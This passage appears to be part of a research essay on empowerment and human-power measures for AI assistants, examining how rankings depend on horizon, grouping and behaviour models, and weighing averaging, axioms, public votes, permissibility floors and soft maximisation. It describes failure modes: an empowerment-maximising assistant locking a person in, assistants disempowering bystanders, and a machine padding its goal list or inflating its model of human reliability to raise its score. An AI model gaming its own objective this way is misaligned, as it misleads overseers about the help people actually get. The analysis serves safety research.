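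A woman on an open grid who can step in four directions or wait can reach 25 cells in three steps, which gives her 4.64 bits of empowerment. If the doors lock after her first step and hold her in whichever of five cells she has chosen, she has 2.32 bits. The 25 cells include those five, so the open grid scores at least as high under every grouping. The algorithm reverses the order, giving her 0.71 bits on the open grid and 2.32 behind locked doors, so an assistant that maximised this score would have a reason to lock her in. The order reverses because two random steps on the open grid hide most of the effect of her first step, whereas the locked doors preserve it.

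The result also fails for measures that allow for human error, but this may be an advantage because these measures describe choices among many options more realistically. Heitzig and Potham's individual power can be lower with twenty options than with six for the same error-prone person, even if the twenty include the six. Leaving aside discounting, if she always picked the best action for each goal, A would give her at least as much individual power as B for any list of goals about where she ends up and any exponent ζ. This is because no mixture of actions succeeds more often than the best action in it.

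### How often two measures agree

Proofs show which rankings can't change, but not how often the others do. The nearest thing to a count comes from simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who compared empowerment with a measure they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal G and the path of states that follows:

I(G; path) = H(G) − H(G | path)

This measure is how much an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. With five equally likely goals, it can't exceed log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It is zero if she would act the same way whatever she wanted. It doesn't depend on whether she succeeds, so someone observing the lift learns 0.9 bits about which floor a passenger wants both before and after the buttons are swapped.

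They used the same random situations as in their comparison with individual power, and treated each set of 50 as the states of one environment. The person had one step to achieve her goal, which was one of the five outcomes. On average, the outcome revealed 0.50 of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about her goal. Another 1.69 bits stayed hidden because of chance, and 0.14 because two or more goals sometimes called for the same action.

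Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of 1,000 environments. Their mean Kendall rank correlation was 0.75. This statistic is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the two measures ordered roughly 88% of pairs the same way. Goal revelation and individual power agreed less, with the same top state in 41.8% of environments and a correlation of 0.62.

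The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, in a further 300 environments of each size:

| Outcomes | Actions | Mean Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.70 |

The measures agree on the best state more strongly than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they describe the agreement as close to a coin flip, because two measures that each picked one of 50 states at random would agree only 2% of the time. Disagreements about the best state were also often mild. The state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. But the researchers point out that their environments favour agreement. Every outcome is a possible goal, so nothing corresponds to the board of useless switches, and no button leads to the wrong goal by design.

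These figures compare different measures, not different settings of one measure. The horizon was always one step, and the researchers drew new environments for each size instead of merging or splitting outcomes in the old ones. So the figures don't show how often a change of horizon or grouping would reorder the same 50 states.

### Experiments that change a setting

In the clearest experiment on settings, which is also one of the oldest, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of a grid and mapped five-step empowerment for an agent that could step in four directions or wait. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could perceive where the box was.

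| | Agent perceives the box | Agent doesn't perceive the box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can push the box | Highest near the box | Same everywhere |
| Agent can't push the box | Lowest near the box | Lowest near the box |

Whether the agent perceives the box determines which states count as different outcomes. If the agent can push the box, perceiving it turns a flat empowerment map into one with a peak. If the agent can't push it, perceiving it changes nothing, as expected from the rule that splitting a group of states adds nothing unless the agent can influence the difference. For an agent that perceives the box, empowerment is highest beside a box it can push and lowest beside one it can't. Whether the box can be pushed affects what the agent's actions do in the world, so this last comparison partly involves a change in the facts and not just in the settings.

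The same researchers mapped empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. With five steps, scores ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (about 46). With one step, an agent walled into a tiny room can score as high as one in an open field, and with a hundred steps every cell has the same score.

The maze results are also somewhat encouraging. Cells with high five-step empowerment tended to be a short average distance from all the others, so empowerment over a short horizon reflected something about the whole maze. In 2008, Anthony and colleagues found a similar relationship between empowerment and how central a state is, both in a world with a pushable box and in random networks. The relationship broke down when the box was too far away for the agent to reach within the horizon. Rankings may therefore be fairly stable across horizons in worlds that have a similar structure throughout.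 A person's life is not uniform in this way if an exam or an illness three years from now changes what she can do.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) warn in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* that the horizon, the length of a step and the amount of noise in the model depend on one another, and that designers must choose them anew for each domain. If the noise is too small compared with the distances between outcomes, nearly every action sequence counts as distinct, so every state scores close to the maximum and the ranking loses its meaning.

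Few researchers test long horizons, perhaps because doing so takes a lot of computation. Exact methods, such as the one in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), list every possible action sequence. With a choice between only two actions every hundredth of a second, there are about a thousand trillion sequences for the next half second.

Yang and colleagues' study, later renamed *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, has some of the most extensive robustness checks among studies of assistants. In one of its grids, the assistant helps the user by pushing a box into a hallway, where the box blocks the bystander. Yang and colleagues varied what the assistant could do, from pushing adjacent boxes to moving any box and freezing the bystander in place. They also trained it on four scores, which were their estimate of empowerment, the variance proxy, the number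 of states the user could reach, and the entropy of those states. The bystander lost influence in all four example grids under all four scores. When they moved the key and the goal in one of the grids, the bystander lost influence in 106 of 110 layouts. A later version used more varied layouts, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that the bystander lost influence in 27–56% of them.

This is good evidence that the harm to bystanders doesn't depend on one particular formula. It doesn't test whether the harm depends on the settings, because all four scores assume that the user moves at random, every experiment used a horizon of three steps, and the estimate of empowerment counted only a person's own position as the outcome. A longer horizon might well show a greater loss for a bystander behind a blocked hallway, since most of what she can no longer reach may be more than three steps away.

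To find out how often settings reverse rankings, a researcher would have to rank a fixed set of situations, change one setting at a time and count the pairs that swap places. No published study seems to have done this for empowerment. In small grid worlds, it would take little computing time. Yang and colleagues report that training on one layout with one score took 55 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, testing five horizons on each of their four example grids would take about 20 minutes, or somewhat more for the longest horizons.

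## Ways of choosing the settings

A designer could count how often rankings reverse to see how much they depend on the settings, but she would still have to choose the settings. People who work on decisions under uncertainty face similar choices, and some of their procedures could help her.

### Acting only on rankings that always hold

A cautious machine could act only on rankings that hold under every defensible setting. This rule would let it choose between a bus pass that covers ten places and one that covers eight of those ten, but not among Grace's three gifts.

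*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews rules of this kind for options that each have a range of expected values. A strict rule ranks one option above another only if its lowest value is at least as high as the other's highest. In an example with four options, this rule doesn't rank any pair. A milder rule requires only that the option's lowest value be at least as high as the other's lowest, and its highest at least as high as the other's highest. In the same example, it singles out one option. Neither rule ranks any of Grace's gifts above another. The home system ranges from 0 to 6 bits, the course ranges from 1 to 3.58, and the pass always gives 3.32, so in every pair the gift with the higher maximum has the lower minimum.

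If Grace loses nothing by ignoring a gift, having it ranks at least as high as having nothing under every setting, so the machine could still offer all three and let her pick one. When she isn't there to ask, it has to keep track of what it has already done. Otherwise it might swap her ten-place pass for the home system, and later swap that for the eight-place pass. The rule allows each swap, but together they leave her with less than she started with.

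Someone also has to decide which settings are defensible. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) addresses a similar problem, in which a very large number of parameter sets may fit a person's observed preferences, and counts only the simplest ones. That makes sense for fitting data, but a simple grouping of states isn't necessarily a fair one. A designer can also get any result she wants by excluding settings. If the designer accepts only a one-year horizon and life circumstances, Grace's bus pass ranks first, the course second and the home system last, and the machine will treat that ranking as indisputable.

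### Averaging over settings

Averaging always gives an answer. Philosophers who are unsure which moral theory is right sometimes score each action under every theory and add up the scores, weighted by how much they believe each theory. *Accounting for Context* (2026) gives the example of a robot choosing between two rooms. A utilitarian theory gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, while a theory based on duties gives them 0 and 3. The weights depend on the room. Utilitarianism has a weight of 0.2 for the left room, which scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The duty-based theory has a weight of 0.4 for the right room, which scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot goes right. If the duty-based theory gave the right room 0.4 instead of 3, that room would score 0.16 and the robot would go left, although each theory would still favour the same room as before.

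The same problem appears when we give Grace's six combinations of settings equal weight:

| What we average | Home system | Bus pass | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 3.00 | 3.32 | 2.05 |
| Number of outcomes | 32.5 | 10 | 5.7 |

Bits and numbers of outcomes rank the options in the same order under any single setting, so the choice between them doesn't matter until a designer averages across settings. Then it determines whether Grace gets a bus pass or a set of lights.

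The result of equal weighting also depends on which settings the designer lists. Suppose the designer adds a third grouping, which merges the 64 lighting settings in pairs and gives the home system 5 bits. With equal weight on the three groupings, the home system averages 3.67 bits and now scores higher than the pass.

Averaging at least makes the weights explicit, and a designer can test how much they matter. With the original two groupings, the pass has the highest average in bits as long as the grouping that counts every physical difference has a weight below about 55%. People who disagree about the exact weight may well agree that it is below that level. The meaning of the weights is less clear. In ethics, a weight is usually the probability that a theory is true, but a grouping of states can't be true or false unless it stands for a view about what matters. A designer who treats the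 weights as probabilities has therefore accepted that the settings carry values.

### Axioms and named parameters

Heitzig and Potham derive as much as they can from axioms and publish the rest as named parameters. The main advantage is that they can translate a parameter into a consequence people can discuss without the mathematics.

The parameter ξ controls how strongly Heitzig and Potham's measure protects the people with the least power. Suppose several people each have 1 bit (a free choice between two goals), and one of them loses it. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 of the others can't make up for this loss, however large the gains are. This limit is one person at ξ = 1 and seven at ξ = 3. But at ξ = 1, gains to two others outweigh the loss once each of them has more than 2 bits. People can judge whether these trade-offs seem right without knowing the formula.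 Heitzig and Potham accept that their protection of the least powerful may look extreme, and suggest that the idea of minimal individual rights could justify it.

The objection to using axioms is that they are value judgements too, and that they often allow several formulas. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow three kinds of formula for adding up power over time. One favours steady power, one favours fluctuating power and one favours neither. They chose the first because they wanted the machine to even out people's power over time.

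The order in which a measure combines people and moments is also a value choice, though no parameter sets it. Suppose two people share a car for two days, and whoever has it has 3 bits of power while the other has 0. They can take turns, or one of them can keep it for both days. Heitzig and Potham's measure first combines everyone's power at each moment and then combines the moments, so the two arrangements tie. Their appendix also gives the opposite order, which first combines each person's power over the two days. Under that order, with ξ = 2, the other exponents at 1 and no discounting, taking turns scores −1.34 bits and one person keeping the car scores −2.02. Heitzig and Potham give mostly practical reasons for the first order, including that it yields a measure of everyone's present power and matches common practice in climate economics.

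Whether an axiom is plausible can also depend on what the options represent. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) treats independence as attractive for bundles that a person receives whole, and for sets of possible outcomes when nobody knows which will happen. A menu that somebody chooses from is neither, and the case of the train and the two cars gave a reason to doubt independence for menus. Heitzig and Potham use a similar axiom for goals.

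These objections show that axioms don't make a measure neutral. Axioms still help, because a critic who dislikes a result can find the axiom responsible for it and argue against that axiom.

### Learning from language and behaviour

A machine could instead use what people write and do to learn which outcomes or goals to distinguish. It would then have to do some of the inference about preferences that empowerment was meant to avoid.

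Heitzig and Potham answer that the machine needs only statistics about what people in general might want, so it couldn't go wrong by misreading a particular person. Even estimating what people in general might want is hard. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, collected single-player games that people had invented and built a model that generates new, human-like ones. They describe existing models as still far from capturing the richness of everyday goals.

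Population statistics also work poorly for people with unusual goals. Suppose Dana wants to play wheelchair rugby, which one person in 1,000 wants to do, while one in five wants to watch football. If a machine weights goals by how common they are, getting Dana into the sports hall adds 0.001 to her sum and getting her into the stadium adds 0.2. An unweighted list would treat the two equally, but only if wheelchair rugby is common enough to be on it. Statistics about wheelchair users would be better, and statistics about wheelchair users of Dana's age who like team sports better still. But each narrower group requires more information about Dana.

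Statistics can also record adaptive preferences. In a country that has long banned women from driving, few women may mention it as a goal.

Still, Heitzig and Potham's distinction seems real. A list of what people might want is much less intrusive than a profile of what Dana wants today, and outsiders can check one list more easily than millions of profiles. The distinction blurs in their middle ground, where the machine gradually learns a person's actual goals. How fast it learns and unlearns them would be another setting. A machine that learned too quickly might also confirm its own guesses. For example, it might guess that Lucy wanted to study, give her the course instead of the rail pass, and then see her studying.

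### Asking the people affected

The simplest way to choose the settings is to ask the person. Ann could tell the machine that she cares which page is visible, not which hand turned it. This still relies on her stating preferences, but it requires much less of her than stating her goals. She could answer once, and the machine could use the answer for thousands of decisions without learning what she is reading or why.

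Choosing the settings becomes harder when one setting has to serve many people. Sen wanted people to select and weigh capabilities for each purpose through public discussion, and a council could organise similar discussions about a machine that helps its residents. But voting on the settings one at a time can give a result that nobody supports. Suppose three residents vote on which of the three gifts people like Grace should get.

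| Resident | Grouping | Horizon | Action set | Gift that ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Life circumstances | One year | With help | Bus pass |
| Second | Life circumstances | Five years | Without help | Bus pass |
| Third | Every physical difference | Five years | With help | Home system |
| Majority on each setting | Life circumstances | Five years | With help | Course |

The majority's settings put the course first, although no resident's own settings do. If the residents voted on the gifts directly, the bus pass would win by two to one. They could vote directly on a few important decisions, but not on everything the machine does. They could also vote on complete combinations of settings, but in this case each resident would back a different one.

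A public process also leaves out people who can't take part, such as small children and future generations, as democratic government often does. Asking the public is still worthwhile, because a council can explain its decision to residents, hear their complaints and change the settings later. Residents get less opportunity to question or change a default set by a programmer.

### A floor instead of a target

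All the procedures so far are meant to find settings that make the measure good enough to maximise. A less demanding option is to use the measure only to rule out actions that take power away from people, which a designer could do instead.

Heitzig and Potham describe a permissibility condition of this kind, under which the machine may take an action only if it doesn't expect people's power to fall in the long run. Let P(s) be people's combined power in the current state s. The formula turns power into a cost, 2^(−ηP), which grows as people lose power. If power stayed at its current level forever, the discounted total cost would be 2^(−ηP(s))/(1 − γ_r), where γ_r is the machine's discount factor. An action is permissible if the future it leads to has an expected total cost no higher than that:

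E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−ηP(s))/(1 − γ_r)

Here s′ is the next state and L is long-term power. Within this limit, the machine could help its user with ordinary tasks and learn what she wants in the usual way.

Suppose a person has 3 bits of power now and η = 1. One action, like taking a course, lowers her power to 2 bits for one step and then raises it to 4 bits permanently. Another, like taking an addictive drug, raises it to 4 bits for five steps and then lowers it to 2 bits permanently.

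| Action | Cost at γ_r = 0.9 (limit 1.25) | Cost at γ_r = 0.5 (limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Course | 0.81, permissible | 0.31, forbidden |
| Drug | 1.73, forbidden | 0.14, permissible |

The horizon therefore matters as much for the floor as it did for the target. The grouping matters too. If Grace already has the bus pass, exchanging it for the home system is allowed when every physical difference counts, but forbidden when only differences in life circumstances count.

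Even so, a mistake in the settings probably does less damage when the measure is only a floor. A machine that maximises the score has a reason to look for exchanges like this one, because the lights give Grace more bits. When the machine's task is to book her train tickets, it has no such reason, even if a poor grouping would permit the exchange.

A designer could add protection by requiring an action to pass under several settings at once. If it had to pass under all six of Grace's combinations, the machine could never replace the bus pass with the home system or the course. But if Grace had started with the home system, the machine could never replace that either, because the order of any two gifts changes across the combinations. A strict floor depends less on the settings and more on what people already have. The woman in the locked cell has almost no power, so a floor at her current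 level gives the machine no reason to let her out. A designer could instead set the floor at a decent minimum, similar to Nussbaum's thresholds, but would then have to define that minimum.

Heitzig and Potham warn that using human power as a constraint might leave the machine with no permitted action. After a flood, for example, every available action might leave people with less power than they had before, so the machine would have to break the rule or do nothing. Their condition makes this less likely by using people's current power as the baseline, which is lower after the flood. But it then doesn't require the machine to restore what people lost.

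Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which people monitor a measure but never give it to the machine as a reward. They derive a lower bound on how much interactions reveal about people's goals. The bound is calculated from an assistant's logs, using how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many goals on the list an average interaction satisfies. With eight equally likely goals and one satisfied per interaction on average, the bound is 2.25 bits if people succeed 90% of the time and 0.60 bits if they succeed half the time. A drop of that size would be a useful warning. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't want developers to train on this number, because using a measurement as a reward corrupts it. The number also depends on the list of goals, so people still have to choose settings even if they only monitor the measure.

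### When a machine can change its own settings

These procedures all assume that the settings stay fixed once chosen. But a machine that keeps learning may update its list of human goals, how finely its model divides the world, and its picture of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in all three could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and amount to wishful thinking, particularly about human behaviour.

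The machine could easily raise the score without helping anyone. In the town with two certain jobs, Priya's score is 1 bit. If the machine adds fourteen goals that she is sure to attain anyway, such as waking up tomorrow, her score rises to 4 bits. The machine could also change its model of her behaviour. With a menu of 20 options, ζ = 2 and a reliability of β = 2, her score is 0.65 bits. If the machine raises its estimate of β to 4, her score rises to 3.46 bits, though she makes as many mistakes as before.

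A machine would gain from padding its list of goals if training rewards it for whatever score it records later, but not if it judges every plan by its current list, because then the added goals don't count. Wishful thinking can also arise without any plan to cheat. If developers keep whichever of several equally accurate models leads to the highest scores, they will tend to keep models that make the machine's results look better than they are.

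Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that a robot maximising people's ability to attain goals can game the choice of its own goal family. They announce a companion manuscript about this problem and an "architectural repair" for it, but the manuscript doesn't seem to be public yet.

Letting only people edit the list of goals protects the list but not the world model, which the machine has to update to work. Treating every state as a goal doesn't help either, because the machine could then create new goals by dividing the states more finely.

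Predictions can influence the settings as well. If a machine predicts that Tom will never go swimming and therefore doesn't mention the pool, he won't go, and the prediction will look accurate. Heitzig and Potham suggest it might help to ask the model counterfactual questions, such as what Tom would do if nobody acted on the prediction.

### Soft maximisation as a hedge

Heitzig and Potham's main protection against errors in the measure is to stop the machine from maximising it fully. Under soft maximisation, it chooses at random but favours actions with higher scores. The probability of action a is proportional to

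2^(β_r Q(a))

where Q(a) is the action's score in bits and β_r is the degree of maximisation. At β_r = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β_r grows the machine almost always takes the one with the highest score. At β_r = 1, each extra bit makes an action twice as likely.

The designer has to balance two risks. If β_r is high, the machine will choose actions that only seem to empower people. If β_r is low, the machine will sometimes take actions that it correctly rates as harmful. Suppose the machine has 100 possible actions, and 99 of them have the same, correct score. The remaining action either scores 6 bits higher because of an error in the model, or correctly scores 4 bits lower.

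| β_r | Chance of taking the overrated action | Chance of taking the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 39% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.004% |

These chances are for a single decision. Over fifty decisions, even at β_r = 0.5, the machine would have about a 98% chance of taking the overrated action at least once. Soft maximisation therefore mostly delays the mistake. The delay is valuable if people notice the first bad result and can correct the model, but not if that result is irreversible.

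Listing the same action several times also changes these chances, although it does not affect channel capacity. If the machine's action set lists the overrated action eight times alongside the same 99 others, the chance of taking that action at β_r = 0.5 rises from 7.5% to 39%.

A permissibility condition could forbid the harmful action, which would make a low β_r less dangerous. But a condition that relied on the same faulty score wouldn't stop the overrated action. Neither a permissibility condition nor a low β_r would help much against very large errors, such as the 60 bits that a prisoner gains from his light switch when the machine counts whole paths. At β_r = 0.5, an advantage of 60 bits makes an action about a billion times as likely as any other.
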